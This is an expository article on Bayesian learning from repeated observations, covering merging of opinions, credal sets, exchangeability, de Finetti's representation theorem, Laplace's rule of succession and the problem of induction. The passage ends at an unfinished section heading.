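# Exchangeability, stationarity and when repeated observations sharpen beliefs

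## What it means for observations to sharpen a belief

Bayesian probability theory treats learning from repeated observation as a change in an agent's degrees of belief. The standard example is an observer who does not know a coin's chance of heads and forecasts each toss before it happens. The observer learns very little from two tosses. After 10,000 tosses with 6,500 heads, almost anyone would put the probability of heads on the next toss close to 0.65. Whether the observer has good reason to do the same depends a good deal on what they believed about the tosses before the first one, and less on the coin than one might expect.

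If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the tosses form an infinite sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ The observer's *credences*, or degrees of belief, form a probability function $P$ over events that concern this sequence, such as the third toss landing heads or the long-run frequency of heads being exactly 0.65. When the observer learns that an event $E$ has happened, they update by Bayes' rule to the conditional probabilities $P(X \mid E) = P(X \cap E)/P(E)$. The initial function $P$ therefore already fixes what the observer will believe after every possible run of tosses.

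For the coin, a natural $P$ comes from two suppositions. The coin has some fixed chance $\theta$ of heads, with the tosses independent given $\theta$, and the observer spreads credence over the possible values of $\theta$ according to a prior distribution. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, a particular string of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads has probability

$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\theta = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}.$$

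The forecast probability of a head on the next toss is the probability of that string followed by a head, divided by the probability of the string alone, which equals $(k+1)/(n+2)$. *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) uses this observer as its example of successful learning.

If an observer sees no reason to prefer the uniform prior to another and declines to pick one, philosophers and statisticians represent the observer's beliefs by a *credal set*, a set of probability functions. The set is often pictured as a committee, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), with each function representing one member's opinion. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest value any member gives it (strictly, the infimum), and the *upper probability* is the largest (the supremum). After each toss, members who gave the observed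 result probability zero drop out, and the rest update by Bayes' rule.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, pairs a sceptic, whose prior density $8(1-\theta)^7$ favours low chances of heads, with an optimist, whose prior density $8\theta^7$ favours high ones. The rest of this section uses a small committee made up of these two and every weighted average of them. Before the first toss, the committee's lower probability for heads is 1/9 and its upper probability is 8/9.

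### Three senses of sharpening

When people say that evidence sharpens a belief, they may mean that the *posterior concentrates*, that is, the observer's updated distribution over $\theta$ becomes narrower. For the coin, the posterior is centered near the observed frequency $k/n$, with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{(k/n)(1-k/n)/n}$. With 6,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, that is about 0.005.

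They may instead mean that the *prediction improves*. The natural comparison is with an insider who knows $\theta$ and so forecasts $\theta$ at every toss. By the strong law of large numbers, $k/n$ tends to $\theta$, so the uniform observer's forecast $(k+1)/(n+2)$ tends to the insider's, whatever the value of $\theta$.

Or they may mean that the *interval* between lower and upper probability *narrows*. After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the sceptic forecasts $(k+1)/(n+9)$ and the optimist $(k+8)/(n+9)$. The other members' forecasts fall in between, so the interval's width is $7/(n+9)$, whatever the outcomes of the tosses.

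All three happen together for this coin, but they are distinct. In one of QuantEcon's simulated runs, the true chance of heads was 0.65 and 386 of 600 tosses landed heads. By then the committee's interval had shrunk to about 0.635–0.647, which excludes the true chance. Nothing has gone wrong, because the width of a credal interval measures how far the members still disagree with one another, and they can all be slightly off in the same direction after seeing the same slightly unlucky tosses.

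A sharp credence also need not be a confident one. The observer who settles on 0.65 has a precise opinion about the next toss but remains quite unsure how it will land. Credences do converge to 0 or 1 for events that the whole sequence decides, such as the long-run frequency being above 0.6, but only because the evidence eventually reveals whether those events occur. Under other rules of learning, even this convergence can fail. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen study Jeffrey conditioning, which generalises Bayes' rule to evidence that shifts the probabilities of some alternatives without making any of them certain. They show that, under suitable conditions, a credal set that initially assigns an event the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 can converge to exactly 0.8.

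A credence can be sharp before any tosses have been observed. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a case due to the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn of coins with unknown biases. For every coin with chance $\alpha$ of heads, the urn holds another with chance $1-\alpha$. Every prior that respects this symmetry gives heads on the first toss a probability of exactly 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, a prior that put nearly all its weight on the coins being fair still gives heads a probability near 1/2 on the next toss, while a prior that put nearly all its weight on the coins being two-headed or two-tailed now gives nearly 1. One observation has widened the forecast from the single value 1/2 to the interval from 1/2 to 1. Narrowing therefore has to be proved for a given credal set, and some sets never narrow at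 all.

### Merging, weak merging and strong merging

The comparison between observer and insider has a standard definition. Let $Q$ be the probability function of someone who knows the process and $P$ that of the observer. At each date take the gap between their forecasts of the next outcome,

$$g_n = \max_a \left| P(x_{n+1}=a \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(x_{n+1}=a \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| .$$

$P$ *merges* to $Q$ if $g_n$ tends to zero with $Q$-probability one. $P$ *weakly merges* to $Q$ if the average of $g_1,\dots,g_n$ tends to zero. Weak merging allows the observer to make infinitely many bad forecasts, provided that the share of dates with bad forecasts tends to zero. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) developed such notions in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* to study whether players of infinite games reach an equilibrium.

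A small change to the coin example shows the difference between merging and weak merging. Suppose that tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on each use a fresh coin, whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and all other tosses use the old coin. An insider knows every coin's chance of heads. The observer knows the schedule and gradually learns the old coin's chance, but can do no better than forecast 1/2 for each fresh coin. The gap between their forecasts therefore does not converge to zero, so the observer does not merge with the insider. But fresh coins become increasingly rare, with only 20 in the first million tosses, so the average gap does converge to zero and the observer merges weakly.

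Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out that an agent whose beliefs merge only weakly can still do well on average if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Over a long enough horizon, an agent who always does what looks best under $P$ will earn an average payoff within any chosen margin of the best that anyone could earn knowing $Q$. Mistakes on increasingly rare tosses have little effect on this average when payoffs are bounded. If the stakes on tosses 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on grew along with the gaps between them, payoffs would be unbounded and the guarantee would no longer hold.

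*Strong merging*, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins introduced in 1962, is the older and much more demanding idea. It covers the entire infinite future instead of only the next toss, and requires that $d_n$, the largest difference between the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ give to any future event given the first $n$ tosses, tend to zero. Blackwell and Dubins proved that this happens with $Q$-probability one whenever $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$, which means that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$.

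The proof works with the likelihood ratio $Z_n$, the probability that $Q$ gave to the observed tosses divided by the probability that $P$ gave to them. Under $P$ the expected next value of $Z_n$ is always its present value, and absolute continuity is enough to make it converge to a limit $Z$ which is positive with $Q$-probability one. As QuantEcon derives,

$$d_n = \frac{E_P\left[\,|Z - Z_n| \,\mid\, x_1,\dots,x_n\right]}{2 Z_n}.$$

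Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the two functions must assign nearly the same probabilities to future events, because otherwise some possible outcome would still change the ratio substantially.

The sceptic and the optimist satisfy this condition in both directions, since neither assigns zero probability to anything the other gives positive probability. They therefore merge strongly, and each is certain beforehand that they will. Stewart and Nielsen report that Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1990 that the theorem extends from pairs to committees. If a closed, convex credal set has finitely many extreme points, all absolutely continuous with respect to one another, then its members merge uniformly and its intervals close. The committee in this section meets these conditions, with two extreme points.

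Neither the sceptic nor the optimist, however, merges strongly with the insider. The insider knows that the chance of heads is 0.65, and so gives probability 1 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65. An observer with a smooth prior gives this event probability 0 after any finite number of tosses, because a smooth posterior, however concentrated, puts no weight on a single point. So $d_n$ equals 1 for every $n$. An observer could merge strongly with the insider only if their prior put positive probability on exactly 0.65.

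Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997), in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, prove that agreement about the next outcome implies agreement about any stretch of future outcomes of fixed length, even a distant one. The observer and the insider can therefore keep disagreeing only about events of unbounded length, which few decisions depend on. Even when strong merging occurs, it can be very slow. In QuantEcon's simulation of 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, $d_n$ between sceptic and optimist still averaged 0.299 after 2,000 tosses. By then, their forecasts for the next toss differed by 7/2009, or about 0.0035. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an agent that has to act on the next few outcomes.

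### Learning a parameter without predicting any better

An example from Jackson and colleagues, which Al-Najjar and Shmaya retell, shows that a posterior can close in on the true parameter without the predictions converging too.

If an observer knows that a coin is fair, they can describe its tosses as independent, each with a 1/2 chance of heads. They can also describe them as a lottery over complete histories, in which one infinite sequence $\omega$ of heads and tails is drawn uniformly at random and then revealed one toss at a time. The two descriptions agree on the probability of every event. In the lottery description, the "parameter" is $\omega$ itself.

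After $n$ tosses the observer's posterior is uniform over all the sequences that begin with the $n$ observed results. As $n$ grows, these sequences agree with the true one for longer, and the posterior converges to the truth in the usual mathematical sense, which statisticians call *consistency*. But the posterior always gives probability 1/2 to the sequences that continue with heads, so the forecast for the next toss is still 1/2 after a million tosses. Anyone who knew the parameter would forecast every toss with certainty. The two forecasts therefore differ by 1/2 at every date, and even weak merging fails.

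An observer can also predict well without learning the parameter. Suppose the fair coin came from either a red box or a blue one, and the box's colour makes no difference to the tosses. If the parameter is the colour, then from the first toss the observer predicts as well as someone who knows the colour, but never learns it. So neither consistency nor good prediction implies the other, and "the posterior converges" is uninformative until one has said what the parameter is.

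Jackson and colleagues propose two tests for a sensible parameter. First, it should be *learnable*, meaning that the forecasts of an observer who starts without it merge with those of someone who knows it. Second, past outcomes should not help someone who knows it forecast the far future. The published version, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999), calls such a parameter *sufficient for prediction*. For the coin of unknown bias, the complete sequence of tosses is not learnable. A parameter that records only whether $\theta$ is above or below 1/2 is learnable but insufficient, since someone who knew only that could still use past tosses to improve their forecasts. The bias $\theta$ passes both tests.

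### Where learning comes from

An observer who treats all infinite sequences alike, as with the fair coin, looks completely open-minded but learns nothing about the next toss from any number of previous ones. The same is true of anyone who judges the tosses independent with known chances. If the chance of heads is $c$, then two heads have probability $c^2$, and the probability of a second head given a first is $c^2/c = c$. In the lecture's example, one agent is certain that the chance is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Their forecasts stay 0.45 apart however many tosses they observe, and a credal set made up of the two would keep its interval from 0.30 to 0.75.

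The uniform observer differs in a respect that is easy to miss. Given $\theta$ the tosses are independent, but the observer does not have $\theta$, and in the observer's own credences they are not independent at all. A first head has probability 1/2, two heads have probability 1/3, and so the first head raises the probability of a second to 2/3. For any prior with a positive mean,

$$P(x_2 = 1 \mid x_1 = 1) = \frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]} = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]} .$$

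Seeing the first head raises the observer's probability of heads on the next toss by the variance of the prior divided by its mean. If the variance is zero, the probability doesn't change. The observed tosses are evidence about the unobserved ones only because the observer is unsure of something that all the tosses have in common.

Only some kinds of dependence between tosses let evidence accumulate. Suppose somebody is certain that each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. That person changes the forecast in response to the latest toss and ignores the earlier ones, so a thousand tosses are no more informative than one. A gambler who thinks that tails is "due" after a run of heads also believes in dependence. The observer of the coin believes in a dependence that does let evidence accumulate, but so far this has come from assuming a fixed, unknown chance behind the tosses.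 De Finetti's theorem derives the same dependence from a judgement about the tosses alone, that their order does not matter. The question is then which judgements of this kind are enough for observations to sharpen a belief, and in which of the three senses.

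## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

An agent judges a sequence *exchangeable* if the order of the outcomes makes no difference to the agent's probabilities. With three tosses, for example, the strings 110, 101 and 011 must all have the same probability, and so must 100, 010 and 001. In general, the requirement is that

$$P(x_1=a_1,\dots,x_n=a_n) = P(x_1=a_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_n=a_{\pi(n)})$$

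for every string of outcomes $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and every permutation $\pi$ of the positions. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first $n$ members are exchangeable for every $n$.

The probability of a string of tosses then depends only on its length and the number of heads in it. Arbitrary beliefs about ten tosses take $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ numbers to specify. Poirier (2010) explains in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that exchangeable beliefs take only ten, $q_1,\dots,q_{10}$, where $q_k$ is the probability that the first $k$ tosses all land heads. The probabilities of all other strings follow by subtraction. For example, the probability of 110 is $q_2-q_3$.

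Exchangeable tosses are always identically distributed, since swapping any two tosses leaves the probabilities unchanged. But identically distributed tosses need not be exchangeable. If the person who is certain that each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 gives the first toss an even chance of heads, every later toss also has an even chance. Yet 110 has a probability of 0.045, while its reordering 101 has a probability of 0.005.

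Tosses that are independent and have the same known chance of heads are exchangeable, because the order of the factors does not affect a product. But exchangeable tosses need not be independent. The uniform observer does not regard the tosses as independent, yet still gives 110, 101 and 011 the same probability, 1/12 each.

Exchangeability describes what an agent knows about a process, which may differ from how the process works. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of draws with replacement from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. Nobody chose the composition at random, and no draw physically affects another, but the draws are dependent in the agent's credences because each one is evidence about what is in the urn. Philosophers and statisticians dispute when an agent is entitled to treat a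 sequence as exchangeable, but the mathematical consequences of doing so do not depend on the answer.

One can also test a forecasting rule for exchangeability directly, using two conditions from Fortini and Petrone that are jointly necessary and sufficient. The forecasts may depend on how often each outcome has occurred but not on when it occurred, and at every date the next two tosses must be as likely to be head-tail as tail-head. A forecaster who gives extra weight to recent tosses therefore does not have exchangeable beliefs. Neither does someone whose probability of heads starts at 1/2 and moves to 0.6 after a head but 0.3 after a tail, since head-tail then has probability 0.20 and tail-head only 0.15.

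### The theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that every string of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads has probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

The distribution $\mu$, called the *mixing measure*, is unique. Any such mixture is exchangeable, because the integral depends on the string only through $k$ and $n$. The converse is surprising, because it implies that an agent who has judged only that order is irrelevant must have the same credences as someone who believes in a fixed unknown chance $\theta$ and has a prior $\mu$ over it. Poirier stresses that the existence of the prior is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption.

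According to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, Jules Haag defined exchangeable events at the 1924 International Mathematical Congress in Toronto and offered an incomplete proof of the representation theorem. De Finetti reached the concept independently and proved the theorem rigorously. He called such events "equivalent", and the word "exchangeable" came later, from either George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet.

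Pólya's own urn shows how little the theorem requires of the physical set-up. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, somebody returns the ball together with another of the same colour. The draws plainly influence one another, and the chance of red keeps changing. But a particular string of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}},$$

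whatever the order of the reds. This is precisely the probability that the uniform observer gives to $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin. No amount of data on the colours could distinguish Pólya's urn from a coin whose bias somebody picked uniformly at random and then left alone.

The theorem also holds for outcomes of many other kinds. With a die, the mixing measure is a distribution over the possible lists of six chances. With real-valued measurements, it is a distribution over all the probability distributions that a single measurement might have. In symbols,

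$$P(x_1\in A_1,\dots,x_n\in A_n)=\int F(A_1)\cdots F(A_n)\,d\mu(F),$$

where $F$ ranges over possible distributions of a single outcome. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved a general version in 1955 for outcomes in any compact Hausdorff space, a class that includes every finite set and every closed, bounded interval. Some such condition is necessary, since Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed a counterexample in 1979 for outcome spaces with no topological restrictions.

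Hewitt and Savage's proof treats exchangeable probability functions as points in a convex set. Its key idea is that the independent, identically distributed sequences are the extreme points of this set, like the corners of a polygon, and every other point is a weighted average of them (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024, *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*). Similarly, the ergodic decomposition expresses every stationary process as a weighted average of ergodic ones.

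### A proof with urns

Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* sets out in full a more elementary proof for tosses. The proof starts with a finite sequence. Suppose an agent finds $N$ tosses exchangeable and then learns that exactly $M$ landed heads, but not which ones. Every arrangement of the $M$ heads among the $N$ positions is then equally probable. The agent's probabilities are therefore the same as for drawing every ball, one at a time without replacement, from an urn of $N$ balls, $M$ of them marked "heads".

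Normally the agent does not know $M$. Their probability for a string of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads is then an average over urns, weighted by the probability of each possible total:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{M} P(M \text{ heads in } N)\;\frac{(M)_k\,(N-M)_{n-k}}{(N)_n},$$

where $(M)_k$ stands for $M(M-1)\cdots(M-k+1)$. This equation is exact, and it requires only that the $N$ tosses be exchangeable.

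Let $N$ grow while $n$ stays fixed. Removing a few balls from a huge urn barely changes its composition, so draws without replacement become nearly independent. If 60% of the balls are marked "heads", the probability of two heads in two draws is 0.333 with ten balls and 0.3598 with a thousand, compared with 0.36 for independent draws. In general, the fraction in the formula approaches $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, where $\theta=M/N$ is the proportion of heads in the urn.

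The weights in the average form a probability distribution for this proportion. By Helly's theorem, these distributions converge to a limiting distribution $\mu$ as $N$ grows through some subsequence. Substituting both limits gives de Finetti's formula. The distribution $\mu$ is unique because $q_k$ is the average of $\theta^k$ under $\mu$, and these averages determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1.

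The last step depends on the sequence being infinite. If an agent considers only twenty tosses exchangeable, the agent's beliefs about them are a mixture over urns with twenty balls, and the argument cannot continue to larger urns.

### Why the forecasts settle

The mixing measure in the proof is the distribution of a limiting frequency, so the argument for convergence begins by showing that the frequency has a limit. This does not require any talk of chances. Let $f_n$ be the frequency of heads in the first $n$ tosses. All pairs of tosses have the same covariance, so expanding the square gives, for $n<N$,

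$$E\left[(f_n-f_N)^2\right]=(q_1-q_2)\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $n$ grows, however large $N$ is. For the uniform observer, $q_1-q_2$ is 1/6, so the frequency after 10,000 tosses typically differs by no more than about 0.004 from the frequency after any larger number of tosses. De Finetti proved the stronger result that the frequencies converge with probability one under $P$. This is a strong law of large numbers for exchangeable events, and Cifarelli and Regazzini report that he derived his representation from it. The limit of the frequencies is the $\theta$ in the theorem.

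The agent does not know $\theta$ but learns about it from the tosses. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule changes the mixing measure to

$$d\mu(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta)}{\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{n-k}\,d\mu(t)}.$$

The factor $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ is largest when $\theta$ equals the observed frequency of heads. If that frequency holds steady, the factor's value there grows exponentially with $n$ relative to its value at any other $\theta$. If 70% of the tosses land heads, for example, the data are 1.24 times as probable under a bias of 0.7 as under a bias of 0.6 after 10 tosses, and about 2.4 billion times as probable after 1,000. Differences in prior weight between 0.6 and 0.7 therefore soon become negligible, unless one of the weights is zero.

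The forecast for the next toss is the average of $\theta$ under this updated measure. Once nearly all the weight is close to the limiting frequency, the average is close to it too. De Finetti stated the result in terms of observable quantities. For any margin of error and any level of confidence, there is a date after which, with at least that much confidence, all the agent's forecasts stay within the margin of the observed frequency. The agent therefore expects its forecasts to merge with those of an insider who knows $\theta$.

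All of these probabilities are the agent's own. Poirier points out that "almost surely" in the theorem commits the agent to believing that a limiting frequency exists, but does not guarantee that one does. Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of heads never converges, although the uniform observer was certain beforehand that it would, and the observer's forecasts swing between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

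The frequency can also converge while the forecasts remain poor. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecasts of an observer with a uniform prior approach 1/2, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every later toss. An agent with exchangeable beliefs can't learn the pattern, because its forecasts depend only on the counts of heads and tails.

### Laplace's rule

After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the uniform observer's forecast for heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which statisticians call *Laplace's rule of succession*. The denominator is $n+2$ because the forecasts for heads and tails, $(k+1)/(n+2)$ and $(n-k+1)/(n+2)$, must add up to 1. The posterior is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(n+3)}$, where $m$ is the forecast for heads.

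Suppose that 7 of the first 10 tosses land heads. Laplace's rule gives a forecast of 8/12, or 0.667, for heads on the next toss, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. The observer has moved towards 0.7 but still finds a fair coin plausible. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is 701/1,002, or 0.700, and the standard deviation is 0.014, which puts a fair coin about fourteen standard deviations from the forecast.

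The uniform prior is a distribution over an unobservable quantity, but it is equivalent to a judgement about the tosses themselves, that every possible number of heads is equally probable before any tosses are made. In ten tosses, for example, each of the eleven totals from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11. Poirier traces this judgement to Thomas Bayes. An agent with exchangeable beliefs who makes this judgement for every number of tosses must forecast by Laplace's rule.

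Other beta priors give similar rules. If the parameters of the prior are $a$ and $b$, the forecast is $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$, as though the agent had already seen $a$ heads and $b$ tails. In QuantEcon's lecture, the sceptic has $a=1$ and $b=8$, and the optimist has $a=8$ and $b=1$. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed setting both parameters to 1/2. The table gives each agent's forecast, with the posterior standard deviation in brackets.

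| Prior | 7 heads in 10 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform ($a=b=1$) | 0.667 (0.131) | 0.700 (0.014) |
| Jeffreys ($a=b=\tfrac12$) | 0.682 (0.134) | 0.700 (0.014) |
| Sceptic ($a=1$, $b=8$) | 0.421 (0.110) | 0.695 (0.014) |
| Optimist ($a=8$, $b=1$) | 0.789 (0.091) | 0.702 (0.014) |

After ten tosses, the sceptic still thinks tails more likely than heads. After a thousand, the sceptic's and the optimist's probabilities of heads differ by 0.007, about half of either agent's posterior standard deviation.

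### What the theorem leaves to the prior

De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a mixing measure exists but does not restrict its form, so agents with exchangeable beliefs can differ in how much they learn from the tosses. The agent who is certain that the chance is 0.30 has a mixing measure with all its weight on that value, and never learns. Another agent, whose mixing measure is split between 0 and 1, is certain that all the tosses will land the same way, and needs to see only one toss to become certain of the rest.

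Bayes' rule multiplies prior weights, so it can never raise a weight of zero. Suppose an agent gives no weight to biases between 0.6 and 0.8 and spreads credence evenly over all the others, but the coin's actual chance of heads is 0.7. As the agent observes more tosses, the posterior concentrates just below 0.6, because those values fit the data best among the biases the agent has not excluded.

After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent's forecast is about 0.598, and the posterior probability that the bias is above 0.8 is roughly one in a thousand. With more tosses, the posterior concentrates near 0.6, so the agent becomes more certain of a bias that is wrong by 0.1. The forecast also approaches 0.6 and never merges with that of an insider who knows the chance.

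The fit of a bias $\theta'$ to a long-run frequency $\theta$ depends on the *relative entropy*

$$D(\theta\,\|\,\theta')=\theta\log\frac{\theta}{\theta'}+(1-\theta)\log\frac{1-\theta}{1-\theta'},$$

since the probability of the data under $\theta'$ falls short of its probability under $\theta$ by a factor of about $e^{-nD}$. For a frequency of 0.7, $D$ is 0.0216 at 0.6 and 0.0282 at 0.8, which is why 0.6 wins although both are equally far from 0.7 in the ordinary sense. If the coin's actual chance were about 0.707, the two values of $D$ would be equal. The evidence would then favour first one edge of the gap and then the other, and the agent's forecasts would swing between values near 0.6 and values near 0.8 without ever settling.

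A mixing measure with *full support* avoids this problem because it gives positive weight to every interval of biases, however short. For tosses, full support ensures that the forecasts approach the observed frequency whenever that frequency converges. The uniform prior, the sceptic's prior and the optimist's prior all have full support.

Full support is harder to arrange when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, because the prior must then cover a vast space of distributions. Thomas Ferguson made it a requirement for a usable prior in 1973, together with a posterior that one can actually calculate. His *Dirichlet process* meets both requirements, as Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026) recount in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*. It starts from a finite measure $\alpha$ over the possible outcomes, and every observation adds one unit of weight at the observed value. The probability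 that the next outcome falls in a set $A$ is

$$\frac{\alpha(A)+\text{number of past outcomes in }A}{\alpha(\text{all outcomes})+n}.$$

If the only outcomes are heads and tails and each starts with weight 1, this is Laplace's rule. Even the Dirichlet process covers only distributions whose support lies within that of $\alpha$, so an agent who assigns no initial weight to a region of outcomes rules out every distribution that gives that region positive probability.

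### Finite sequences

If we draw both balls without replacement from an urn holding one red ball and one black ball, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws. In such a mixture, where $\theta$ is the probability of red, the probability of two reds is the average of $\theta^2$ under the mixing measure. Two reds have probability zero here, so the measure would have to put all its weight on $\theta=0$. Two blacks also have probability zero, which would require all the weight to be on $\theta=1$, so no mixing measure exists.

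The example fails because no third draw could be exchangeable with the first two. At least two of the three balls would have to match in colour, but every pair of draws would have the same probability of matching as the first pair, which is zero. De Finetti studied when a finite exchangeable sequence can be extended, and by how many steps.

Draws without replacement from an urn with known contents are negatively correlated, because each red ball drawn leaves fewer reds behind. Draws in an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated. A gambler who thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads therefore cannot have exchangeable beliefs about a coin that could be tossed indefinitely, although similar beliefs about a shrinking deck of cards could be exchangeable.

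De Finetti's formula is nearly right for the early part of a long finite exchangeable sequence. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error. If each of $n$ exchangeable draws has $c$ possible outcomes, some mixture of independent draws gives every event concerning the first $k$ draws a probability within $ck/n$ of its actual probability. With no limit on the number of outcomes, the error is at most $k(k-1)/(2n)$.

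The bound without $c$ has a short proof. If the $n$ outcomes are balls in an urn, drawing $k$ balls with replacement differs from drawing $k$ without replacement only when the draws with replacement pick the same ball twice. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same ball with probability $1/n$, so the chance of any repeat is at most $k(k-1)/(2n)$. Averaging over the possible contents of the urn gives the bound for any exchangeable sequence.

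The constants depend on which of two conventions is used for the distance between probability distributions. Diaconis and Freedman use twice the largest difference in the probability of any event, so their figures are $2ck/n$ and $k(k-1)/n$. Gavalakis and colleagues use the same definition but print $k(k-1)/(2n)$ for the bound without $c$. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) lists that figure beside $2ck/n$.

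The example of the red and black balls shows which constant belongs to which convention. Any mixture of independent draws gives two matching colours a probability of at least 1/2, because $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2 \ge 1/2$, while the actual probability is zero. The largest difference is therefore at least 1/2, and a mixture with all its weight on $\theta=1/2$ attains this bound. With $k=n=2$, the formula $k(k-1)/(2n)$ also gives 1/2, which is exact for the plain difference but half the correct value for the doubled one.

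For a binary sequence of 1,000 exchangeable draws, treating the first 10 as tosses of a coin with unknown bias changes no probability by more than 0.02. For the first 100, the bound is 0.2, a much weaker guarantee. The dependence on $k/n$, the fraction of the sequence considered, is unavoidable in general. For an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates Diaconis and Freedman's finding that the gap between draws with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn.

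The approximation can fail completely near the end of a finite sequence. Someone who knows that a deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and has seen 51 of them, can be certain of the last card's colour.

Drawing without replacement does not always have this effect. If an urn holds 1,000 balls and the agent considers all 1,001 possible numbers of reds equally probable, the agent's credences about the draws are the same as the uniform observer's about the first 1,000 tosses of a coin. Laplace's rule then holds exactly for every draw. After 999 draws with 700 reds, the agent's probability that the last ball is red is 701/1,001.

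## Whether exchangeability is a judgement one should make

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic does not guarantee the resemblance, and anyone who argues that it has held so far, and will therefore continue, has assumed the very thing in question. De Finetti's theorem supplies a reply, which one can set out as an argument with three premises:

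1. The agent's credences obey the probability axioms, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule.
2. The agent judges the sequence exchangeable.
3. The agent's mixing measure has full support, so it excludes no long-run frequency.

Therefore, given enough data, the agent expects future frequencies to be close to the observed ones.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject one of them.

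De Finetti defended the probability axioms by arguing that someone whose credences violate them will accept a set of bets that together lose money however the tosses land. But credences can satisfy the axioms, and even be exchangeable, without allowing any learning. An observer who is certain that the tosses are independent with a known chance has credences of this kind. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, calls such an assumption of independence a refusal to learn from experience and thinks it contrary to the spirit of Bayesianism.

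The third premise therefore matters as much as the second. The earlier example of the agent who excluded biases between 0.6 and 0.8 is a counterexample to Serafino's (2016) claim, in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, that under exchangeability the observed frequency will strongly guide the forecast whatever the prior density.

Even when all three premises hold, the agent may not be learning as a reasonable person would. Hintikka warns that it is unclear which probability distributions represent rational learning from experience. Beliefs about general laws illustrate the problem. After 1,000 heads in a row, the uniform observer gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.999, but gives heads on all of the next 1,000 tosses a probability of only 1,001/2,001, or about a half. This observer always gives the law "every toss lands heads" probability zero. An observer who began with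 1% credence in that law, and spread the rest uniformly, would now favour it by about 10 to 1. Both priors have full support, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

### What the judgement assumes

Hume would probably look for the missing assumption in the second premise. An agent who has seen the fifth toss but not the five-thousandth, and thinks that swapping them would not change any probability, already treats observed and unobserved tosses alike. Serafino similarly describes exchangeability as a belief that future observations will be similar to past ones.

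The argument replaces Hume's vague principle with an exact condition, and it shows that someone who accepts all three premises cannot consistently refuse to learn from frequencies. It does not produce an expectation about the future from logic alone. Whether to accept the second premise depends on what one knows about the sequence. In Serafino's example, a footballer practising penalties is more likely to miss three and then score two than to score two and then miss three, because players improve with practice. Anyone who believes this does not judge the kicks exchangeable.

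With the footballer, we know something specific that breaks the symmetry. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, argues that exchangeability isn't the right attitude even when we know nothing of the kind.

### The alternating sequence

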